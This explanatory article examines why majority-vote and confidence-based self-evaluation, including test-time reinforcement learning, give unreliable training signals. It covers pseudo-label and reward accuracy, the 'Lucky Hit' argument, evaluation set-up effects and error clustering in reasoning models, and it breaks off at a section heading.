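# Why label-free self-evaluation, including test-time reinforcement learning, is unreliable across tasks

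## What the methods read and how they use it

Label-free self-evaluation estimates whether a language model's answer is correct using only the model itself. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-Free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it as evaluation without true labels, external tools or supervised training. It is attractive mainly because true answers are expensive to collect, and for hard enough questions nobody has them.

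Researchers also use such estimates to train models, and in 2025 several groups began using them as rewards for reinforcement learning. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a model answers the same unlabelled test question many times, and training reinforces the answers that match its most frequent one. The results vary widely. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The model's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

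### Samples, answers and labels

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program randomly draws one according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different text on different runs. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. A low temperature concentrates the draws on the most likely tokens, and greedy decoding always takes the single most likely one. Each run produces one sample, usually step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought") followed by an answer.

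To compare samples, a program has to isolate the answer in each one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, did this for arithmetic by taking the first number after the words "The answer is". Two samples with different reasoning then count as agreeing if their extracted answers match. This works best for tasks whose answers are easy to compare, such as numbers and multiple-choice letters, because two essays, or two programs that do the same job, rarely match word for word. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, list the lack of suitable extractors and comparison rules among the limits of voting methods.

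A ground-truth label is the correct answer from a source outside the model, such as an exam's official key. Label-free methods do not use it when they judge or train, though researchers still need it afterwards to check whether the method worked. Some methods instead use a pseudo-label, which is an answer that the model itself produced and that the method treats as correct.

### Three sources inside the model

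State-based self-evaluation means judging an answer from the model's own samples, probabilities or activations, with no label and no outside checker.

The simplest signal these methods use is agreement among samples. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes sampling N reasoning paths, extracting the final answer from each, and choosing the most common one. This is the majority answer, even if its share is below half. Suppose the true answer to a question is 12 and eight samples give 7, 7, 7, 12, 12, 5, 9 and 30. The majority answer is 7, and its share, three in eight, can serve as a confidence score.

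Token probabilities are cheaper to read, since one sample is enough. A common score is the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens,

$$\frac{\log p(y_1\mid x)+\log p(y_2\mid x,y_1)+\dots+\log p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})}{T},$$

where x is the question and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens; low entropy means high confidence. Researchers usually grade such scores by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) found an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86 for mean log-probability on factual answers, even in a model with only one billion parameters.

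What the score measures depends on which tokens it covers. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that after a chain of thought, the probability of the final answer mostly reflects whether that answer follows from the reasoning. A model that makes an early error can still give its final answer a near-certain probability. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning against checkable answers, now a standard stage of training, weakens the link between likelihood and correctness.

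Hidden activations are the third source. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. Wang, Zhang and colleagues average the hidden states over an answer's tokens at each layer, then score the shape of the path these averages form from the first layer to the last. Many other methods train a small classifier, called a probe, on the hidden states of answers already marked right or wrong. Because probes need these labels, they fall outside the strict definition of label-free self-evaluation.

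These sources overlap, since the last hidden states determine the token probabilities and the samples are drawn from those probabilities. But they can still favour different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Greedy decoding got 56.5% right and a majority vote over 40 samples got 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the sample's length-normalised probability did not help, giving 74.1%. The model assigned nearly the same probability to all its samples, so the probabilities did not separate correct solutions from incorrect ones. In a separate test on a GPT-3 model, picking the single most probable sample improved accuracy much less than voting did.

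### External checks and the model's own verdict

An external check is a test whose result does not depend on the model, such as running a program on test cases or passing a proof to a proof checker like Lean. External checks often need no labels either, so "label-free" is a broader category than "state-based". He and colleagues give the example of integration. Finding an antiderivative can be very hard, but a program can test a proposed one by evaluating it numerically at a few points. A wrong answer fails this test even if the model has become confident in it.

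Asking the model "is this answer correct?" is harder to classify, because the score is a token probability, but of a verdict on the answer that a second prompt has to elicit. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) showed models their own answers to multiple-choice questions, asked for "True" or "False", and used the probability of "True" as the next token as the score. The wording of that prompt can matter as much as the answer. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, a small Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.548 with one wording and 0.620 with another.

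The verdict's usefulness also varies by model and task. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, it gave Qwen-7B an AUROC of 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the length-normalised probability of the answer itself. On TruthfulQA, it lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, which is worse than guessing, because the verdicts tended to endorse wrong answers more strongly than right ones. It seems best to treat the stated verdict as a borderline case, useful mainly for comparison.

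### Selecting answers and changing weights

Each of these signals can be used in two ways. The first leaves the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) unchanged. A program uses the signal to return the highest-ranked sample or the majority answer, or to withhold an answer when confidence is low. The second turns the signal into a reward and updates the weights. A reward computed only from the model's own outputs or internal state is called an intrinsic reward. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the field in much the same way, into methods that use more computation on a question and methods that update the system's state.

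Most of the training experiments use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model produces a group of G samples, and each sample i receives a reward r_i. The algorithm then computes how far each reward lies above or below the group's average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

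Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is the standard deviation of its rewards. The result, A_i, is the sample's advantage. The update makes samples with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and a cap limits the size of each update.

In the eight-sample example above, a majority reward gives 1 to the three samples that answered 7 and 0 to the other five. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so the 7s get an advantage of about +1.29 and the rest about −0.77. The update pushes the model towards 7 and away from 12, the true answer. The advantages would be the same if 7 were right. If all eight samples had agreed, every advantage would be zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a question contributes no gradient, apart from any penalty for drifting from the original model.

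A signal can work for selecting answers but fail for training, or the reverse. When the weights are fixed, a mistake on one question doesn't affect other questions. In training, the mistake changes the model that produces the next round of signals. In runs recorded by He and colleagues, the majority reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Conversely, a vote that picks a wrong answer is useless for selection, but it may still give most of the samples the correct reward.

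Some methods fall in between. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* describes computing confidence once, on the frozen model, then fine-tuning the model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions where confidence was low. Fine-tuning changes the weights, but the signal stays fixed because it was computed beforehand.

### How researchers measure the results

Pass@1 is the accuracy of a single sample. Researchers average it over several samples to reduce noise; Zuo and colleagues drew 16 per question in their main experiments. Maj@n is the share of questions on which the majority answer among n samples is correct. Pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of k samples is correct.

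Training can raise maj@k without raising pass@k even when the reward is derived from correctness labels. *DeepSeekMath* reported this result after training its model with a reward model that had learned from such labels. It interpreted the result to mean that training had increased how often the model gave correct answers it could already reach, but had not added to its fundamental capabilities.

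Two further measures describe the quality of the training signal. Label accuracy is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct, which equals maj@n when the pseudo-label is the majority answer. Reward accuracy is the share of individual samples that get the reward a true label would have given them. In the running example, the pseudo-label is wrong, so the question adds nothing to label accuracy. Three of the eight rewards are still right, because 5, 9 and 30 are wrong answers and received zero. The other five rewards are wrong, because the three 7s are incorrect but were rewarded, and the two 12s are correct but were not.

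Four benchmarks recur in these experiments:

- AIME is an invitational mathematics exam for strong US secondary-school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.
- AMC tests mathematics at the level of the easier contests through which students qualify for the AIME.
- MATH-500 tests competition-style mathematics with 500 problems, graded from 1 to 5 in difficulty.
- GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with multiple-choice questions that a web search does not easily answer.

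Zuo et al. and He et al. used open models of roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so we can't infer from their scores what the strongest current systems can do.

### Where the ideas came from

The training half of the idea is older than large language models. He and colleagues trace it to two methods for training classifiers with few labels, entropy minimisation (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) and pseudo-labelling (Lee, 2013). Entropy minimisation trains a classifier to be confident on unlabelled examples, on the reasoning that the boundary between two classes should run through regions with few examples. A classifier with low confidence on many examples has probably drawn its boundary through a region that contains many of them. Pseudo-labelling trains a classifier on its own top prediction for each unlabelled example, as if that prediction were the correct label.

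A later method, Tent, applied entropy minimisation at test time, adjusting only a small set of the model's parameters on unlabelled data. Niu and colleagues describe this as simple and requiring little computation, but note that it assumes confident predictions are usually correct. When they are wrong, the method can reinforce the mistakes. This main weakness was therefore known before anyone tried the approach on language-model reasoning.

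Voting came from the 2022 self-consistency paper by Wang, Wei and colleagues. It improved accuracy on nearly every task they tried, but the gain depended heavily on the model. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B gained 17.9 points, while the much weaker UL2-20B, which started at 4.1%, gained only 3.2. Wang and colleagues also suggested using the votes to produce fine-tuning data. According to Zuo and colleagues, Huang and colleagues did this the same year by fine-tuning on the reasoning that led to majority answers. TTRL replaced the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and took new votes as the model changed.

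Both lines of work assume that an answer is more likely to be correct when confidence or agreement is higher. Wang, Wei and colleagues offered a reason for this, which is that a problem often has many valid routes to its one right answer, whereas faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same wrong answer twice. They also found that on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, the share of samples backing the majority answer correlated strongly with accuracy. That is good evidence for one benchmark. As the number of samples grows, the majority answer settles on the one the model is most likely to give, so the vote is right only if the true answer is more probable than each wrong one. Calculating the signal does not test whether this condition holds.

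## Test-time reinforcement learning from majority votes

Test-time reinforcement learning depends on that condition more than plain voting does, because it trains the model on whichever answer wins. Zuo and colleagues start with an already trained model and a set of test questions without their answers. For each question, their program runs the following loop:

1. The model writes 64 samples.
2. The program extracts the final answer from each sample and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
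3. Each sample whose answer matches the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and every other sample gets 0.
4. The program keeps 32 of the 64 samples, and GRPO updates the model's weights with them.
5. When the question comes round again, the updated model votes afresh, so the pseudo-label can change.

*SelectTTRL* (2026), a later method that keeps this rule and only chooses which questions to train on, writes steps 2 and 3 as

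$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(y_j) = a\}, \qquad r(y) = \mathbf{1}\{f(y) = \hat{a}\},$$

where N is the number of votes (here 64), f(y) is the final answer in sample y, and the bold 1 equals one when the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark, then tested each copy on the same questions it had trained on. Training took 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over AMC and 80 over AIME 2024. It used no true answers, but by the time of the test, the model had already answered each AIME question about 5,000 times.

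In the earlier eight-sample example, the true answer was 12 but majority voting gave 7, so label accuracy was 0 and reward accuracy was 3/8. The table compares the rewards and advantages from that vote with those the true label would have produced.

| Answer | Samples | Reward from vote | Reward from true label | Advantage from vote | Advantage from true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +1.29 | −0.58 |
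| 12 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.77 | +1.73 |
| 5, 9, 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 | −0.58 |

In an appendix, He and colleagues use a reward of zero for a correct minority answer as an example of a correct reward. Under their own formula, that reward is incorrect, like the rewards for the two 12s here.

### The "Lucky Hit" argument

Zuo and colleagues use the term "Lucky Hit" for cases where a wrong answer correctly gets zero reward even though the pseudo-label is also wrong. They use this to explain why TTRL works on AIME 2024, where the majority vote is usually wrong. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training there, label accuracy was 37%, but reward accuracy was 92%. The model's answers were so scattered that the most frequent one made up only 16.6% of the samples. A wrong pseudo-label therefore matched few samples, and most of the rest were also wrong, so their zero rewards were correct. On this account, a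 weaker model can get more accurate rewards because it makes more mistakes and spreads them more widely.

The published numbers are consistent with this. Every reward is right when the pseudo-label is right. A wrong pseudo-label produces wrong rewards only for samples that gave the majority answer or the true answer. The pseudo-label was right on 37% of questions, and 92% of all rewards were right. If x is the reward accuracy on the wrongly labelled questions, then 0.92 = 0.37 + 0.63x, so x is about 0.87. The majority answer and the true answer together therefore made up only about 13% of the samples on those questions.

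However, the vote's 92% reward accuracy is only about five points higher than that of a rule that gives every sample zero. The untrained model got 12.9% of its AIME samples right, so that rule would be about 87% accurate. The model would learn nothing from it, since every advantage would be zero.

Which samples get a 1 matters more, and when the pseudo-label is wrong, every sample that gets a 1 is a wrong answer. At the start of the AIME run, about 16.6% of samples got a 1, about 12.9% were correct, and 8% of all rewards were mistaken. These figures imply that about a third of the positive rewards went to wrong answers. The estimate is loose, because the 12.9% figure may come from a different sampling temperature.

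Reward accuracy also counts every sample equally, while GRPO does not. The advantages within a question sum to zero, so in the example the three 7s together carry as much weight as the other five samples. If only 5 of 64 samples had backed the wrong answer, those 5 would carry as much weight as the other 59. Scattered errors raise reward accuracy, but half of the weight on a wrongly labelled question still goes towards making a wrong answer more likely. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation also gives extra weight to questions where nearly all rewards are the same. A question with a very scattered vote is one of these. Whether such updates do lasting damage depends partly on whether they push the model in the same direction across questions.

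Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, tested the Lucky Hit argument directly by running TTRL on AMC problems with either free-form answers or four options, using the same questions, model and optimiser. Accuracy rose steadily with free-form answers, but with four options it rose at first and later collapsed. Reward accuracy exceeded label accuracy by 0.246 in the free-form runs but by only 0.001 in the four-option runs, where different mistakes often led to the same letter.

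This is good evidence that lucky hits are real and that they depend on the number of possible answers, although adding options also lets the model guess or eliminate answers, which somewhat confounds the test. TTRL can still help on multiple-choice questions. In Fan and colleagues' own medical experiments, it raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on four multiple-choice benchmarks from 63.5% to 67.1%.

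Later work gives less reason to rely on wrong labels producing correct rewards. *TR-ICRL* (2026) makes the same argument for a method that gives the model its rewards as messages, and reports a label accuracy of 16.56% and a reward accuracy of 71.71% on AIME 2024. By the arithmetic above, about a third of the rewards on wrongly labelled questions were mistaken, compared with 13% for Zuo and colleagues. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of training collapse. It measures the harm from each one by how much the advantages differ between the pseudo-label and the true label, the same comparison as in the table above. When the researchers could correct only some of the labels, choosing them by a measure based on this difference worked, while runs that used other selection strategies still collapsed.

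Sampling more answers per question would not remove the problem, because the majority answer can still be wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such errors generally can't be identified without outside supervision.

### Where the gains landed

The table gives percentage accuracy before and after TTRL for eight of the models that Zuo and colleagues tested. The results are from 2025 and cover open models of that time.

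| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
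| Qwen3-8B, non-thinking mode | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

Nearly all the large gains are in mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, which is multiple choice, the changes range from −1.4 to +4.9 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had the only loss, about three questions out of 198, which is too small to show that training harmed it. But it did not improve there, while it gained 27.3 points on AIME. The four-option format probably explains part of this difference, but the three models with the largest GPQA gains were tested in the same format.

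Mistral-Nemo's fall on AIME amounts to a few samples at most, because with 30 questions and 16 samples each, a score of 0.8% is four correct samples out of 480. When a model is almost never right, majority voting gives it almost no correct answers to reinforce. Mistral-Nemo gained about ten points on each of the two easier mathematics benchmarks.

The gains from TTRL can't come only from teaching the model to give in one attempt the answer it would previously have reached by voting. On AMC, the average single-sample accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original 16-sample vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the new votes taken during training, which improve as the model does. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each benchmark in turn and found that its accuracy rose on the others, so it had not simply memorised the winning answers.

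In one case, though, the gain does look like a shift towards outputs the model was already likely to produce. On AIME, the sampled accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 7.7% to 15.8% after training, but its score under greedy decoding stayed at 20.0%.

Zuo and colleagues also split MATH-500 by its five difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately. Length here is the mean number of tokens per response.

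| Level | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 | 71.2 | 45.4 | 2,339 | 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 76.2 | 43.2 | 2,125 | 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 | 76.3 | 40.0 | 2,121 | 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 58.7 | 26.2 | 1,775 | 784 |
| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 | 39.2 | 16.8 | 1,751 | 985 |

They conclude that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn from the harder questions. That is plausible, since a vote can only reinforce answers the model already produces. But missing knowledge can't explain the "before" columns, where the untrained model wrote its longest responses to the easiest questions and did worse on them than on levels 2, 3 and 4.

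### Training on true labels, and runs that failed

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test questions with their true answers to set an upper bound for TTRL. TTRL's accuracy curve came close to the curve for this run, and they take this as evidence that learning without labels can nearly match supervised learning.

We don't find this comparison very informative. The model can learn to answer most MATH-500 questions correctly, and the two methods give identical rewards whenever the majority vote is right. AIME would have been a harder test, because label accuracy there rarely exceeded 50%.

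The second reason is that very poor rewards also work well for this model on this benchmark. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* lists the gains on MATH-500 from a separate project with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. True labels added 24.6 points, majority votes 23.2, rewards for only incorrect answers 21.2, and random rewards 15.8. Because random rewards achieved almost two thirds of the gain from true labels, the near-tie between votes and true labels is weak evidence of the votes' quality.

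Zuo and colleagues show two TTRL runs on AIME 2024 that failed outright. The model's entropy stayed high throughout both, meaning that it never settled on its answers. They attribute the failures to temperature and training batch size in the figure caption, but to temperature and the number of passes over the data in the text, so the exact cause is unclear. In the main experiments, they used a temperature of 1.0 for the Qwen2.5-Math and long-reasoning models and 0.6 for the rest. They argue that the higher temperature encourages exploration, which matters more on difficult benchmarks, and that small, difficult datasets need more passes.

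This sensitivity is a practical problem because someone without labels can't tune these settings by watching accuracy. Zuo and colleagues suggest monitoring entropy, the average majority reward and the share of samples that match the majority answer. Those measures would have revealed the two failed runs, but they would not reveal that a model is settling on wrong answers, since its entropy falls and its samples agree more, as in a successful run.

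### How much of the gain is format or length

Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 55.8% on MATH-500, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 60.5%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba built for mathematics, scored only 46.7%. These scores probably depend partly on how well the test set-up suited each model.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised this concern in a 2025 review of seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They compared each paper's starting scores with official or standardised ones and found that most of the papers had substantially underreported them. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the original did under a proper evaluation. They argue that better prompts, answer extraction, sampling temperatures and output limits could have produced the same improvement without training. The review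 did not include TTRL, but its starting scores can be checked in the same way.

Liu and colleagues measured how much the prompt template affects scores. A template is the fixed text that a program wraps around each question, such as an instruction to reason step by step. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 0% with the template that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, 50.6% with Alibaba's own template, and 69.0% with the bare question. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated many models under one standard procedure, with settings tuned for each model. The table lists these MATH-500 scores beside those for TTRL.

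| Model state and test conditions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, sampled, TTRL's main results | 32.7 | 46.7 |
| Untrained, greedy, Alibaba's template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| Untrained, greedy, no template | 61.8 | 69.0 |
| Untrained, standardised re-evaluation | 51.7 | 64.3 |
| After TTRL, sampled | 73.0 | 83.4 |
| After TTRL, greedy | 80.0 | 84.2 |

For their greedy comparison, Zuo and colleagues took the starting scores from Liu and colleagues' results with Alibaba's template, which gives gains of 47.0 points for the smaller model and 33.6 for the larger. Measured from Liu and colleagues' no-template scores, the gains are less than half as large, at 18.2 and 15.2 points. These smaller figures are only rough estimates of what training added, because a better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. After training, the larger model roughly matched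 Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which scored 83.6%.

Response length is probably a large part of the explanation. Zuo and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens for all models except the long-reasoning ones. The untrained 1.5B model averaged 2,339 tokens on level 1 questions, so many of its responses must have been at or near the cap. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math models often get stuck repeating themselves. This happened in up to about 40% of MATH-500 responses for the 1.5B version and 20% for the 7B, but only about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

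A response that hits the length cap before it reaches an answer counts as wrong even if its reasoning was sound. It normally can't match the majority answer, so TTRL gives it zero reward. The majority reward therefore also trains the model to finish and to state its answer in a form the program can extract. GRPO adds to this effect. Liu and colleagues show that it divides each response's contribution by its length, so shorter rewarded responses get larger updates per token than longer ones. The fall in response length from 2,339 to 624 tokens fits this account, as does the finding that accuracy rose most where responses shortened most.

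A control that rewards only format gives a more direct estimate. In the figures from Interconnects, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to put its answer in the standard box added 19.8 points on MATH-500, compared with 23.2 for majority voting. Chandak and colleagues quote different figures from the abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, the paper on these experiments: 16.4 points for the format reward and 26.5 for majority voting. In both sets of figures, the format reward produced most of the gain from voting on this benchmark, even though it ignored which answer was more popular.

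MATH-500 is also a doubtful benchmark for Qwen models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) considers whether benchmark problems and their solutions leaked into Qwen2.5's training data, so that even a meaningless reward could prompt the model to recall answers. According to The Decoder, Qwen2.5's rate of completing test problems from memory dropped to zero on a benchmark released after the model. We therefore put little weight on Qwen models' MATH-500 gains as evidence for majority voting.

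The AIME result holds up better. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 20.7% on AIME 2024, well above Zuo and colleagues' baseline of 12.9%, but the score after TTRL was 40.2%. The test has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points in a single run, and Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores vary widely with the random seed. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 20 points in an average over 16 samples. Zuo and colleagues also reported three further runs that scored 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7% with greedy decoding, or 13 to 14 correct answers, compared with 5 before training.

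Gains outside the Qwen family are also harder to attribute to format. *Spurious Rewards* reports that rewards unrelated to correctness often fail to help Llama models, yet TTRL raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by 15.1 points. DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B had already been trained extensively in reasoning and had 32,768 tokens per response, so truncation should have lowered its score much less, but it still gained 17.5 points on AIME.

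## When agreement between samples does not mean correctness

TTRL treats the most frequent answer as correct, so its rewards depend on when that assumption holds.

### Two ways a vote can be wrong

Wang, Wang and colleagues separate two sources of error in a majority vote. Population-majority bias occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. Finite-rollout variation occurs when the samples drawn (also called rollouts) happen to favour an answer other than the most probable one.

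They work out the mathematics for questions with two possible answers and an odd number of samples, m. Let ρ be the probability that a single sample is right. B is 1 if the most probable answer is wrong, which means that ρ is below one half, and 0 if it is right. V is the probability that the vote differs from the most probable answer. The probability U that the vote is wrong is then

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V).$$

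If the most probable answer is right, the vote fails only through bad luck in sampling. If it is wrong, the vote succeeds only through good luck. When ρ is at least γ away from one half, the chance of either kind of luck has an upper bound:

$$V \le \exp(-2m\gamma^2).$$

This shrinks exponentially as m grows, so extra samples remove lucky successes as well as unlucky failures. The table shows how often the vote is right for two values of ρ.

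| Votes | Right if ρ = 0.6 | Right if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The upper bound on V is loose when there are few votes. With fifteen votes and γ = 0.1, the bound is 74%, while the true value is 21%.

As the number of samples per question grows, the share of a benchmark's questions on which the majority vote is wrong approaches the share on which the model is more often wrong than right. Suppose a model has ρ = 0.6 on 70 questions and ρ = 0.4 on another 30. One sample per question gets 54 right on average, a majority vote over fifteen samples gets about 61, and a vote over unlimited samples would get 70. Overall accuracy rises even though voting lowers accuracy on the 30 questions where ρ = 0.4.

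Someone without labels can't tell which 30 those are. A question with ρ = 0.6 and a question with ρ = 0.4 both produce samples that split about 60 to 40, and the counts don't show which side is correct. This is why Wang, Wang and colleagues' proposed method, PC-Dr.DPO, targets only the sampling variation. The size of the majority indicates how likely the vote is to come out the same way again.

Agreement can still predict correctness on average. If the answers a model gives in most of its samples are usually right, a large majority is good evidence for an answer. But researchers can only establish this by testing the model on labelled questions, and the result may not hold for a different model or benchmark.

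### More than two possible answers

With more than two possible answers, the correct answer can win a large vote even if the model is right less than half the time, as long as it is more probable than each wrong answer. With K possible answers, the correct answer always wins a large vote if accuracy is above one half and never does if accuracy is below 1/K. Between those limits, the result depends on how widely the model's errors are spread across the wrong answers.

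A model might answer a question correctly in 20% of samples. If the other 80% is spread evenly over sixteen wrong answers, each has only 5%, and a vote over many samples will be right. If half of the errors are the same wrong answer, that answer has 40%, and the vote will be wrong.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this scatter with a collision index, the probability that two independently drawn wrong answers to the same question are identical. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the index for that question is

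$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

In the earlier eight-sample example, the true answer was 12 and the six wrong samples were 7, 7, 7, 5, 9 and 30. Three of the wrong samples match, so C = (3 × 2)/(6 × 5) = 0.2. If the six wrong answers had all been different, C would have been 0 and the two 12s would have won the vote.

The index has a higher baseline on multiple-choice questions. If a model spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, its index would be about 0.33 with three wrong options and about 0.11 with nine.

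### The same model with reasoning on and off

Many recent models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and Althoubi tested whether this changes how scattered their errors are. Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit this test because a setting in the prompt template turns the long chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. Comparing a reasoning model with a different, non-reasoning one would not isolate the effect, because the two would also differ in training data and often in size.

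Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B in both modes, along with four models from two other families. Each of the eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The table gives the Qwen3 results, and its last column gives the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right. MMLU-Pro is a broad knowledge exam with ten options per question.

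| Benchmark | Model size | Collision index, off → on | Mostly wrong questions, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 → 0.509 | 11.4% → 3.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.297 → 0.487 | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.141 → 0.263 | 79.8% → 17.0% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.096 → 0.193 | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.218 → 0.253 | 30.5% → 6.0% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.163 → 0.594 | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.650 → 0.771 | 47.0% → 33.9% |
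| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.609 → 0.744 | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.601 → 0.748 | 21.4% → 15.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.590 → 0.771 | 18.6% → 11.4% |

The collision index was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. On MATH-500, the 32B model also gave fewer distinct answers, down from 542 to 334, partly because it made fewer mistakes.

The two modes are hard to compare directly because they got different sets of questions wrong. The index can only be computed for questions with at least two wrong samples, and on MATH-500 the 8B model had 117 such questions without reasoning but only 25 with it. Those 25 may have been harder questions on which errors cluster with or without reasoning. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index was again higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough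 questions.

That matched result is fairly convincing evidence of the effect's direction, but much less convincing evidence of its size. The confidence intervals for most of the nine differences include zero, and the comparisons are not independent because they all come from two models. The largest jump in the table, for AMC at 32B, deserves little weight because only seven questions qualified in both modes.

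Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The average share of questions in the last column, which Althoubi calls the "danger zone", fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Althoubi describes this as a smaller set of questions that voting can decide, which is slightly imprecise because the danger zone includes questions with no correct sample, and no vote could get those right.

The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Voting over eight samples instead of using one closed about 25% of the gap to a perfect score, both for the four reasoning configurations and for the four others. On the other benchmarks combined, the reasoning configurations closed 16.3% of the gap, compared with 9.1% for the others.

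It is less clear that concentrated errors make voting worse when some samples are right, but fewer than half. In these cases, the right answer can win only if the wrong answers are scattered. The vote found it 9.8% of the time with reasoning models and 14.4% without. The difference is in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and Althoubi does not treat it as confirmation.

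Althoubi did not train any of the models, but the result is relevant to the Lucky Hit argument for TTRL, which assumes that wrong answers differ from one another. A reasoning model should produce fewer wrong pseudo-labels, but when one is wrong, more of the other wrong samples will probably match it and receive a reward.

### Errors that every sample repeats

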